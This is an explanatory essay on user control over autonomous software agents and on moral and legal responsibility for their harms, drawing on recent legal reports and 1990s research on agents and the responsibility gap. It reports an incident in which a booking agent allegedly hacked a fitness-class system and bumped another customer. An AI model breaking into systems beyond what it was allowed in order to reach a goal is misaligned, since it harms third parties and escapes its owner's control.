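# User control over autonomous software agents and responsibility for what they do

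## How much control, and who answers for harm

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and carrying out steps itself. Suppose a traveller tells a booking assistant to get the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The assistant searches several travel sites, compares the fares, picks one and pays with the traveller's stored card. A minute later, the traveller receives a non-refundable ticket, with no suitcase allowance, for a 5:50 a.m. departure from an airport two hours away.

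For that ticket, the traveller chose the destination and the day, asked for the cheapest option, and provided the card. The program decided which sites to search, whether to count a suitcase fee in the price, whether to use a distant airport, whether to give up the right to a refund, and when to pay. The instruction left all of those choices open, so none of them violated it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, an article on American law, describe a general version of this division, in which the user sets the ends and the agent has considerable freedom over the means. The means can matter to the user as much as the end, for example when a suitcase fee raises the cost of the "cheapest" ticket.

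Delegating decisions to a software agent raises the questions of how users can keep enough control over it and who is morally and legally responsible when it causes harm. The two questions are linked because most people think it unfair to blame someone for what they could not control. It therefore becomes harder to blame users for the decisions they hand over to the agent.

A bad ticket hurts only the person who asked for it, but an agent can also harm other people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. Although the stakes were low, Vos, a senior English judge, cited the case to Australian lawyers in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) as an example of how unsettled liability for agents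 still is.

### The people around an agent

A travel program with fixed rules could handle a crude version of the Lisbon booking by sorting the fares, choosing the first and paying for it. Its programmer would have written every response in advance. Data or experience shapes a learning agent's behaviour, so its programmer has not written out each response. Most agents now on sale are learning agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how they are usually built. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) plans the steps and calls on tools to run a search or update a database. The tools are usually ordinary code that does the same thing every time, but the model may plan the same task differently from one run to the next.

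The owner of an agent is the person or organisation it acts for. An owner who instructs the agent directly is also its user. Ownership in this sense does not depend on holding rights in the software, so a traveller who pays a monthly fee for an assistant is its owner while it books their flights. The developer is whoever built or trained the agent or the model inside it, and the deployer is whoever puts the agent into service, for itself or for others. If an airline offers a booking assistant on its website, the airline is the deployer, and the firm that wrote the assistant and the laboratory that trained the model are both developers.

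One company can fill several of these roles, but they are often divided among different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to study 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and found that nearly all of them depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. So the firm selling an agent often did not build the model that does the planning. This affects both control and blame. According to IMDA, model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's basic behaviour but have little insight into how people will use it, while firms further down the chain know how it will be used but have less opportunity to change its behaviour. Staufer and colleagues found the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run an agent, and the customer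 cannot inspect the model.

### Four powers of control

User control is the owner's power to set what an agent may do, follow what it is doing, stop it and undo its effects. An owner can have one of these powers without the others.

The traveller can first set limits, such as capping the price, ruling out distant airports, or withholding the card. An approval prompt, which is a request that the user permit one action before the agent takes it, works as a last-moment limit. Products differ a good deal in when they require approval. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires it for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, proceeds without it once the user has started the agent. Given the same Lisbon request, ChatGPT Agent might therefore ask the traveller before paying, and Comet might buy the ticket without asking.

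To follow an agent's work, a user must be able to see what it is doing and, ideally, why. Ten of the 30 agents in the index show a detailed record of their actions and the model's written reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from public documents whether anyone can watch an individual run. Even a full record helps only if someone reads it in time, which is difficult when a task takes a minute, as the Lisbon booking did.

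Only 20 of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four run autonomously with no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only options are to halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues drew these figures from published material and did not test the products, so some of the four may have an undocumented stop button, though it would be of little use to users who cannot find out about it.

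Of the user's powers, undoing an action depends least on the agent and most on other parties. The airline decides whether the traveller gets the money back, whatever the assistant's developer has built. The index has headings for approvals, monitoring and emergency stops but none for reversal, perhaps because products so rarely offer it. When an action is final, users have to rely more on their other powers. A refund can make up for a careless assistant's mistake, but if the ticket is non-refundable, only a limit or a stop before payment helps.

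A user's control can also vary within a single product. Staufer and colleagues grade agents on a five-step scale by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Browser agents cluster at approver and observer, but ChatGPT Agent ranges from collaborator to approver, and its chat window also answers plain questions. Users may not anticipate which requests will set off actions in the world. For example, they may not realise that an agent could treat "find me a flight" as a request to search and "get me a flight" as a request to book.

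### Causing harm, being responsible and being liable

The word "responsible" has several meanings. A storm can be responsible for a flood in the sense of causing it, without being to blame. In the philosophy thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) points out that infants and animals can be the main cause of harms for which they bear no moral responsibility. Conversely, parents can be responsible for the results of a young child's mischief even though the child was the main cause.

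Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise, or being bound to answer for what happened. Porter sets out four conditions. The person must (1) have the capacities of a responsible agent, such as being able to act for reasons and foresee consequences, (2) have contributed causally, if only in part, (3) have had control, and (4) have known what they were doing. Someone who fails either of the first two is exempt, so the question of blame never arises. Someone who fails either of the last two has an excuse, unless they lost control or were ignorant through carelessness.

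The third condition, the control requirement, is that a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it. That control can be partial and indirect. Nobody has complete control over anything, and Porter notes that people act through devices and institutions all the time without escaping responsibility. A person who raises a paralysed arm with a lifting device, for example, has enough indirect control over the arm to meet the requirement. So the traveller cannot deny responsibility for the Lisbon ticket merely because a program clicked the button. The cases are harder when people lack even indirect control. Porter describes machine autonomy as independence from direct human intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. The Lisbon booking has a little of each, since nobody pressed "pay", watched the program or mentioned airports. If the program lacks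 the capacities needed for blame and the people around it lacked control or knowledge, there may be nobody to blame, a possibility that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised, and it may exist without moral blame. Four kinds of it matter most for agents. (Whether the traveller has a contract with the airline at all is a separate matter, for the law of authority.)

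A person is negligent when they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and cause that person foreseeable harm as a result. A plumber who forgets to tighten a joint and floods the flat below is negligent.

Strict liability does not depend on carelessness or intent. Under an American rule, an owner who knows a dog is unusually dangerous is liable if it bites a visitor, however carefully the owner restrained it. Mukherjee and Chang mention this rule as a partial parallel for AI systems.

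Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. A bakery pays when its driver scrapes a parked car on the delivery round, even if the bakery chose and trained the driver well.

Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product, such as a kettle whose handle snaps off and spills boiling water on the cook. In many legal systems this liability is strict, so the cook does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

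Vicarious liability and strict product liability fit software awkwardly. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing English law applies to harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by Vos, published it in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the statement's position on both kinds of liability. An AI system is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, although an employer can still be liable for a human employee who misuses it. Strict product liability in Britain currently covers AI inside physical goods, such as robots, but probably not pure software. By contrast, the European Union's new directive expands the definition of "product"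 to include software, as Vos explained in Australia.

Negligence law therefore governs much of what contracts leave unsettled, which is why the main dispute is about fault. Axios describes it as a dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under either rule, a court can divide the damages among several firms.

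### Two supports, and how an agent weakens both

Mukherjee and Chang argue that the existing law on harm from AI relies on either the user's control over the output or the maker's ability to foresee how people will use the system and what harm it may do. If either condition is met, a court can generally find somebody to hold liable. Someone who has a chatbot draft a contract, reads the draft and signs it had control, and so is responsible for the errors. A hospital patient has no control over a diagnostic program, but the program has one narrow purpose, so its maker can foresee how it might go wrong.

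An agent can weaken both supports at once because it has what Mukherjee and Chang call fluid agency. Its behaviour is stochastic, meaning that chance enters at each step, so small differences early in a task can lead to very different results. It is also dynamic, because each response depends on earlier exchanges with the user, and adaptive, because the agent learns preferences that the user never stated. If the Lisbon assistant has learned that its user always takes the lowest fare, its choice of the distant airport comes partly from the user's habits and partly from the program, and nobody will be able to separate the two neatly by reading a log.

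This gives users the appearance of control without much substance. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a non-expert who has an AI system write code and then deploys it, unable to see its security flaws. For makers, the intended use is no longer fixed. A system built to draft contracts may drift, through its dealings with users, into financial forecasting, a use its maker never examined it for. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that courts should look at who had control beforehand, through design and deployment, rather than try to trace each harm to its origin. In high-risk settings this could mean strict liability, reduced for firms that can show they tested and monitored their systems properly. For widespread smaller harms, they suggest no-fault compensation funds.

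The diagnosis is persuasive about the user's side but seems a little too hasty about the maker's.

A developer can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each step that leads to it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the English statement, a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Any developer of a booking assistant can foresee that it will sometimes buy a ticket its user does not want, even though nobody could have predicted the 5:50 departure. Fewer kinds of acts should count as unforeseeable over time. After the Australian fitness class incident, a developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a booking system.

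The user's control also has some legal weight. Under the same statement, much depends on the supervision that someone exercised, or should have exercised, over the system. Pinsent Masons reports that a business user who suffers a loss after ignoring warnings, or after failing to step in when errors first appeared, may recover less in damages.

According to Burges Salmon's summary, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Most of the Singapore working group behind the IMDA paper thought contract and negligence law could deal with many incidents, but the group saw serious difficulty in proving fault when so many firms contribute to one agent. It had no settled answer for cases where everyone took the relevant safeguards and the agent still did something harmful and unexpected. In such cases, the victim is likely to bear the loss under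 a fault-based rule.

Strict liability would move that loss to a firm and spare victims a long argument about which firm did what. The IMDA group worried that it might have no clear limit and might create moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays. Responsibility also affects control, because a deployer who must pay for every bad booking has good reason to build in spending caps and a stop button, while a traveller who never pays has less reason to use them.

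## The personal assistants of the 1990s and the first proposals for user control

Researchers began building software agents for ordinary computer users in the early 1990s. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab and one of the pioneers, predicted in a 1995 interview that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want. Thirty years later, Rogers discussed that prediction with Maes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, and Maes complained that engineers were still neglecting the human side of the design.

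Her own early agents did more modest work than shopping. One sorted e-mail and another answered invitations to meetings.

### When to suggest and when to act

Before these agents, there were two common ways to build an assistant. Users could write its rules themselves, such as "put messages from this list in this folder", but this took skill and the rules needed upkeep. Or a programmer could supply a large stock of knowledge about the task, which was expensive and ignored each user's habits. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) tried having the program learn from its user instead.

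Their mail agent recorded what the user did with each message, along with a description of the message: who sent it, who else received it, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered it. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for the most similar ones in its memory, for example the closest five. Some features counted for more than others. If the sender had been a good guide to what the user did in the past, a match on the sender carried a lot of weight. The agent then predicted an action from what the user had done with those similar messages, and computed its confidence in the prediction:

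confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n/N)

N is the number of remembered messages under consideration. Of these, n₁ led to the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance to the closest of them (a smaller distance means a more similar message). n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding figures for all other actions. Only messages within a maximum distance count towards n₁ and n₂. Their total is n, so confidence is lower when the agent has few similar examples. A negative result counts as zero.

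Suppose a message arrives from a mailing list and the agent finds five similar ones. The user saved three of them in a folder called "Projects", the closest at a distance of 0.9, and left two in the inbox, the closest at 2.0. The agent divides 0.9/3 by 2.0/2 to get 0.3, then subtracts that from 1, which gives a confidence of 0.7 that the message belongs in "Projects".

The user sets two confidence thresholds that determine what the agent does next. If the agent's confidence in an action is above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action, and if its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking. For example, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, an agent that is 0.7 confident about where to file a message would suggest the move and wait for the user to agree. At 0.95 it would file the message itself, and at 0.4 it would show its guess only if the user asked.

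Each kind of action had its own thresholds, so a user could demand more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse. The do-it threshold might be 0.9 for filing a message and 0.99 for deleting one. This mattered because the confidence figure reflects only how well a new message matches old ones. It is not a probability of being right, and it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so the user had to judge that when setting the thresholds.

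The agent could also list everything it had done on its own. The user could tell it not to repeat an action, or could train it with made-up examples. To explain a suggestion, the agent could point to a similar earlier message. These features let the user set limits and follow the agent's work, but they could not restore a deleted message.

Thresholds protect the user only if the agent tends to have low confidence in its wrong predictions. Maes and Kozierok ran seven calendar agents through several months' worth of meeting problems with simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The researchers had only just begun tests with real people, whose inconsistent habits they expected to slow the learning.

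The thresholds also separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do without being asked. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same separation by treating autonomy as a design decision distinct from capability. A present-day approval prompt resembles a suggestion from the mail agent because the user takes the last step in both cases.

### Predictable tools or helpful assistants

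Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought the drawbacks of this kind of help outweighed its benefits. He and Maes debated this at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman favoured "direct manipulation", his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result immediately and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, arranged by year and popularity. When a user moved a slider to limit the length, the longer films disappeared within a tenth of a second, and moving the slider back restored them.

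Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He thought people can take responsibility for their decisions when they understand a tool and can predict what it will do, and that a program that acts on its own initiative makes this harder. He also objected to the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because it encouraged people to hold the computer responsible for failures that a programmer or operator had caused. Asked about cockpits and control rooms, he said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

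He did not object to adaptation that users never notice. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself to the temperature, but pressing the pedal still makes the car go.

Maes replied that the web was too big and disorganised to fit on a chart, and that most of its users had no training. She argued that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she would still take her car to a mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, and she did not mind giving up control over the details if the job was done reasonably well. She accepted that users must understand what an agent does, be able to bypass it and never feel out of control. She also thought users should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software. Two years earlier, in *Intelligent Software*, she had listed this responsibility among the open questions.

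The comparison with a mechanic is a good argument for delegating but a poor one for holding the user responsible for the result. When a mechanic fits the brakes badly, we blame the mechanic, not the customer. A software agent cannot take the blame in the same way, so the blame has to fall on the user, the developer or nobody. Maes's position is easier to accept for the tasks she had in mind. She told the audience she worked on problems where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, did little harm.

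Kasbah, another of her group's agents, suggests a partial answer to Shneiderman. It bought and sold second-hand goods on a user's behalf. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. The seller could not predict how the haggling would go, but knew the lowest possible price in advance. It seems fair to hold the seller to a $9 sale on those terms. Users may not need to predict each step if they can predict the range of outcomes and the agent keeps to its limits.

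During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with that camera, and nearly all his pictures had the background poster in focus and the speakers blurred. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility for not explaining the camera, assigned part to Wexelblat as its user, and thought the manufacturer might deserve a share because the camera gave no warning.

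### Feeling in control and being in control

Maes had said that users must never *feel* out of control, which is a weaker demand than actual control. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied how people use technology, wanted users both to be in control and to feel that they were. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1994) called for a technical design that keeps agents under control, and for reassurance that lets people see that it does. Norman wanted people to be able to find out what an agent had done, trace its steps and undo the ones they disliked. He also wanted agents to take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

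Norman expected people to want a full report of every action at first and to find the reports annoying once they trusted the agent. They would still want to be able to check, just as people look over their bank records even though they seldom find an error. But trust can grow faster than reliability, and someone who has stopped reading the reports may feel entirely in control while mistakes accumulate. Norman thought that giving an agent a human face could make this worse, because people would then expect it to understand things as a human does.

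In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum considered the purpose of user control and proposed that designers judge an agent by its effect on the user's autonomy as well as by its competence, efficiency and reliability. *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), a report on a workshop that the two organised, defines this autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. User autonomy is different from the autonomy of an agent that works unsupervised.

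The report describes four ways in which a system can undermine it. The system may lack a capability that the user needs, make the capability too complex to use, hide how it works, or misrepresent what it can do. For example, a product might have no stop button, or have one that is six menus deep. It might not show users when they need to press the button, or it might claim that the button halts everything when it halts only the current task.

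Friedman found the third problem in learning mail filters, which might delete messages without showing on what basis. She gave researchers some credit for explanations that point to similar past cases, but thought these explanations left the important part hidden. If an agent files a colleague's message under "low priority" and points to three earlier messages that the user filed there, the user still cannot tell whether the colleague's name or the word "budget" decided the matter, and so cannot check whether the agent is following the user's own principles. This is a fair criticism of Maes and Kozierok's design. Their agent had no rules to reveal because it worked directly from remembered examples, but it could have shown how much weight it gave to each feature.

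In Friedman's account, more control does not always mean more autonomy. A user who wants a tidy inbox may achieve it best by leaving the filing to an agent. Friedman also accepts safety limits to guard against malicious users and well-meaning ones with poor judgement.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, thought that agents put the user's goals at risk. In *My Problem with Agents*, he feared that people would gradually simplify their lives to fit the agent's categories, and then believe that the agent understood them. He compared this to people who already arrange their finances to suit the crude databases behind credit ratings. In the 1997 debate, Maes took the objection to be that agents make users dumb. She conceded that she would never learn about cars if someone else always fixed hers, but said that she would rather learn about other things. Her answer addressed lost skills, but Lanier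 was more worried about people's tastes and choices.

The mail agent's design shows, on a small scale, how an agent could help create the preferences it records. Whenever the user approved a suggestion, the agent stored the case as another example. A user who accepted a slightly wrong folder because it was convenient made the same suggestion more likely next time. After a few months, the agent's memory would show a firm preference for that folder.

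This hardly matters with e-mail folders, but Lanier asked what would happen when agents chose medicines or a child's education, and when advertisers learned how to attract the agents. He offered a warning without evidence, but researchers later took up the question. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) describes work at the University of Bristol on agents that control what a user sees and favor some of the user's choices over others.

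### An Asimov law for software

An agent can also do damage by following its instructions faithfully. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", or software robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes their Internet Softbot, which took a request such as "send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", found out which Mitchell the user meant, and planned the commands needed to deliver the memos. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might delete files that nobody could replace.

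Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The law takes priority over obeying orders. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to give softbots something similar, using two kinds of constraint.

A "dont-disturb" constraint requires every instance of a condition that was true when the agent received its order to remain true after each action in the plan. A "restore" constraint lets the agent disturb the condition along the way, but the agent must restore it by the end unless the order requires otherwise. Dont-disturb constraints override orders, and orders override restore constraints. A softbot would therefore refuse to free up disk space if it could do so only by destroying protected files, but it would leave a compressed file uncompressed if the user's request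 required that. It would not have to clean up messes that were there before it started.

For example, a constraint might require that every file either still exist or have a copy on tape. A softbot considering whether to delete paper.tex to save space compares the effects of deletion with this constraint and finds a conflict if there is no copy. Weld and Etzioni give it four possible responses. It can ignore the conflict if the file was already gone at the start. If the command deletes the file only under certain conditions, it can make sure that those conditions do not arise. It can copy the file to tape first, or it can reject the deletion and look for another plan. Here the file exists and the command always deletes it, so the softbot must make a copy or find another way to save space.

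This check is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of what its actions do. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has fully predictable effects, all listed in its description. Suppose a colleague's program reads paper.tex every night. If the description of the delete command omits this dependency, the softbot will find no conflict with a rule against breaking other people's programs and will judge the plan safe.

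The real Internet Softbot could not meet these conditions. Etzioni and Weld wrote that its knowledge of people on the internet would inevitably be "radically incomplete", and that they had not yet implemented their safety ideas. The traveller with the Lisbon ticket would have faced the same problem, because a rule against non-refundable purchases helps only if the agent can identify non-refundable fares before paying.

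The part of Asimov's law about inaction is harder still. To stop people from harming themselves, an agent would have to know what they were trying to do. It might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect its orders and spend all its time looking for dangers. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. Their constraints also could not weigh one harm against another. An agent required to minimize its use of a valuable resource might need to examine every plan.

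Dont-disturb constraints also bind the user. If someone protects a folder and later orders the agent to empty it, the agent will refuse. This is useful against hasty orders, but somebody has to decide what to protect, and nobody can think of everything. Years later Etzioni proposed a different starting point. According to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, his new first rule was that an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. This leaves the law to define harm and determine who is liable for it.

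### Why the developer becomes the target

Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School and Jacob Wobbrock, also at Stanford, examined existing American law in a 1998 conference paper and a longer article the following year. The article, *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1999), starts with ordinary software, where a user gives a command and the program carries it out. Damage is often easy to trace to a user's error, as when a driver steers a car into a wall. An agent keeps working after its user has walked away. The user does not directly control each action and may not learn of it until later.

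Heckman and Wobbrock report that courts look for a human cause, so defences such as "but my agent did it" had not succeeded. A user could instead blame the developer, and the agent's autonomy makes this argument more persuasive. In one of their scenarios, a consultant sends an agent to collect information from a client's server, and the agent damages the system. The client sues the consultant, who claims to have had no control over what happened and blames the developers. Heckman and Wobbrock expected autonomy to implicate developers more often than users in such cases, though users could still sometimes be held liable. Many states had laws against unauthorised access to computers, even without malice, and a user might be held responsible for an agent that accessed a system without permission.

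Adaptation complicates this shift. Two copies of the same agent can behave very differently after a year with different users. According to Heckman and Wobbrock, users have little control over how an agent learns because that depends on its design, which again suggests that the developer is responsible. But negligence requires foreseeable harm, and a developer cannot reasonably foresee every adaptation to every user. Heckman and Wobbrock thought this might be enough to excuse the developer. Adaptation could therefore weaken the case against the user without creating a good case against anyone else.

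This excuse seems stronger for strange behaviour than for ordinary mistakes like the unwanted Lisbon ticket, because a developer can foresee the general type of an ordinary mistake. Some users did have control over learning. Maes and Kozierok's users could correct and train their agents. Suppose one of these agents learned that its user deletes newsletters, then deleted a tax notice that looked like one. If the user had set a low do-it threshold for deletions, they would bear some responsibility for the lost notice.

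Strict product liability could have avoided the argument about foresight, but Heckman and Wobbrock found that it was narrow in the United States. It covered tangible products but not services, so it would probably apply to a mass-market agent but might not apply to a custom-built one. Most states also excluded purely financial losses. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine Stockbroker Stanley, an on-screen agent in a fine suit whose terrible advice costs thousands of people their money. Since Stanley's clients lost only money, most of them would need another claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation. Stanley's convincing appearance could then count against the developer, because people tend to overestimate such characters' competence.

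Heckman and Wobbrock advised developers to let agents decide only questions that facts alone can settle, such as whether a speed exceeds 120 kilometres per hour, and to leave questions such as whether a fabric will look attractive to people. The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply, as in the example of the "cheapest" flight to Lisbon.

Heckman and Wobbrock also recommended that agents adapt slowly enough for people to supervise them, return when their users recall them, and delete themselves after a set time or a long loss of contact. Above all, they argued, users should be able to understand what an agent can do and how it will make decisions. They expected the law to hold the developer responsible for an agent's misconduct when users could not understand these things.

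## The learning robot and the argument that nobody is responsible

Heckman and Wobbrock had suspected that an agent's adaptation might excuse its developer without making anyone else responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel turned this suspicion into a general argument about machines that learn:

1. A person is responsible for something only if they had control over it.
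2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the operator has that control.
3. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

The argument depends on the control requirement in step 1. Matthias says a person has the necessary control only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. He applies this to law as well as morality and mostly treats the two together.

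Step 2 depends on the operating manual. The manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do in normal use. It can be unwritten, as it is for candles. Someone who burns the house down with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

Sometimes neither party has enough control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we blame nobody, and society bears the cost. So Matthias accepts that even without machine learning, nobody is responsible for some losses. He worries that learning machines will make such losses common.

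### Four machines and a programmer who loses control

In a second version of the Mars case, the vehicle steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the operator has given no bad command. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the decision that led to the fall was based on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

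Matthias's other examples come from more familiar settings. An adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist classifies a healthy patient as ill. An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

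These cases arise from changes in programming that have gradually reduced the programmer's control. A conventional programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, the programmer no longer decides the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, so people have to infer what it has learned by testing it. With reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, the machine keeps experimenting after delivery. The lift has to do this to adapt when a week-long conference on one floor changes the traffic, and to adapt back afterwards. Some of its experiments will fail, so the designer has to permit errors for the lift to learn.

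Software agents also act where their creators cannot see them, and a creator may not hear of a fault until much later. Matthias's example is a program that indexes the internet.

The four machines do not support the argument equally well. The cancer program's designer deliberately made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. The designer controlled that choice, which was probably a good one, and so can be answerable for the policy even though nobody could predict which patient would get a false alarm. The lift's maker could have overridden the learning program with a fixed rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. AIBO is the best case for Matthias, because a limit helps only if somebody thinks of it, and galloping may not have occurred to anyone.

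### Why testing does not restore prediction

*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) explains why it is hard for a maker to predict what a learning machine will do, even after thorough testing, so the possibility of testing does not easily answer the argument that nobody is responsible. The paper extends this point to software agents, which often use the same learning methods.

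They start with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a mathematical theory of what a machine can learn from examples. "Approximately correct" means that the learned rule is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε. "Probably" means that training produces such a rule with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of candidate rules, H, and picks one that fits all of its training examples. A standard result gives a number of examples, m, that is enough:

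m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of getting m random examples right, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

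Suppose a mail agent has to learn which messages to delete, and 20 yes-or-no settings define its possible rules. Then |H| is 2²⁰, or about a million. Its developer wants an error rate of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is about 13.86 and that of 1/0.05 is about 3.00. Their sum, 16.86, divided by 0.01 gives about 1,686 examples.

That is a manageable number. But an agent with a 1% error rate that handles 10,000 messages will still get about 100 wrong, and the formula gives every error the same weight. Ninety-nine of the mistakes might involve unread newsletters and the other a court summons. Marino and Tamburrini point out that nothing in the theory prevents the rare errors from being disastrous.

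More data only partly helps. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2,078 examples, but cutting the error rate to 0.1% takes 16,859, and the agent may still make about ten mistakes in 10,000 messages. Matthias had anticipated this kind of answer in a footnote, where he wrote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible.

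The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a developer often cannot check. One of the candidate rules must be close to the right one, but for a task such as recognising tigers in photographs, nobody can write down the right rule to compare. The theory also assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes, and that they come from the same mix of cases the agent will meet later. Some simple-looking rules are hard to learn at all. Marino and Tamburrini cite a proof about rules of the form "A and B, or C and D". (The proof is narrower than they suggest, since a learner that can express such a rule in a different form can learn it efficiently.)

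Developers usually train a system on some examples and test it on others. A good test score is evidence that the system will work on new cases, but not proof, partly because of overfitting. A rule overfits when it matches the training examples at least as well as some other rule but does worse on the full range of cases. It may reflect coincidences in the training data, such as every message from one sender being junk. Marino and Tamburrini quote a textbook report of an experiment on five tasks with noisy data, in which overfitting reduced the accuracy of one common method by 10–25% on most of the tasks.

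A separate test set catches much of this, but not if it has the same peculiarities as the training set. If a developer collects the messages for both sets between June and August, and tax notices arrive in January, neither set will contain one. The agent can then pass its test perfectly and still delete the first tax notice it sees. To rule this out, the developer would have to know that future messages will resemble the sample, but past cases never prove what the next one will be like, which philosophers call the problem of induction.

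So Marino and Tamburrini support Matthias on prediction, but a developer who can't predict each error can still have control. A developer who expects 100 wrong deletions in 10,000, without knowing which, can have the agent move messages to a bin and keep them there for 60 days. The user can then undo most of the errors. This doesn't work for a payment or a sent message, so step 3 of Matthias's argument is more convincing for irreversible actions.

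### Who pays and who is to blame

Marino and Tamburrini nevertheless reject Matthias's conclusion. They think he is wrong to require control for every just assignment of responsibility, when only moral responsibility requires it. The law has long made people pay for harm they did not control. Their examples are parents, pet owners, factory owners whose workers cause damage, and producers of goods. For producers, they cite the legal maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, "whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens". On this view, Sony should compensate the injured child's family because it profits from selling robot dogs, whether or not it could have foreseen the galloping.

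Lawmakers then have to decide which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to distribute the compensation. Marino and Tamburrini want computer scientists to help by assessing the risks, but not to decide alone.

This is a good answer to the legal half of Matthias's argument. He claimed that makers and operators could not be liable, but the producer example shows that a legal system can make them liable without contradicting itself or blaming the innocent. The example of parents is weaker, because it describes parents who are at fault for failing to provide adequate education, care or supervision. The comparison with pets has lasted longer, and lawyers have since based proposals for software agents on it.

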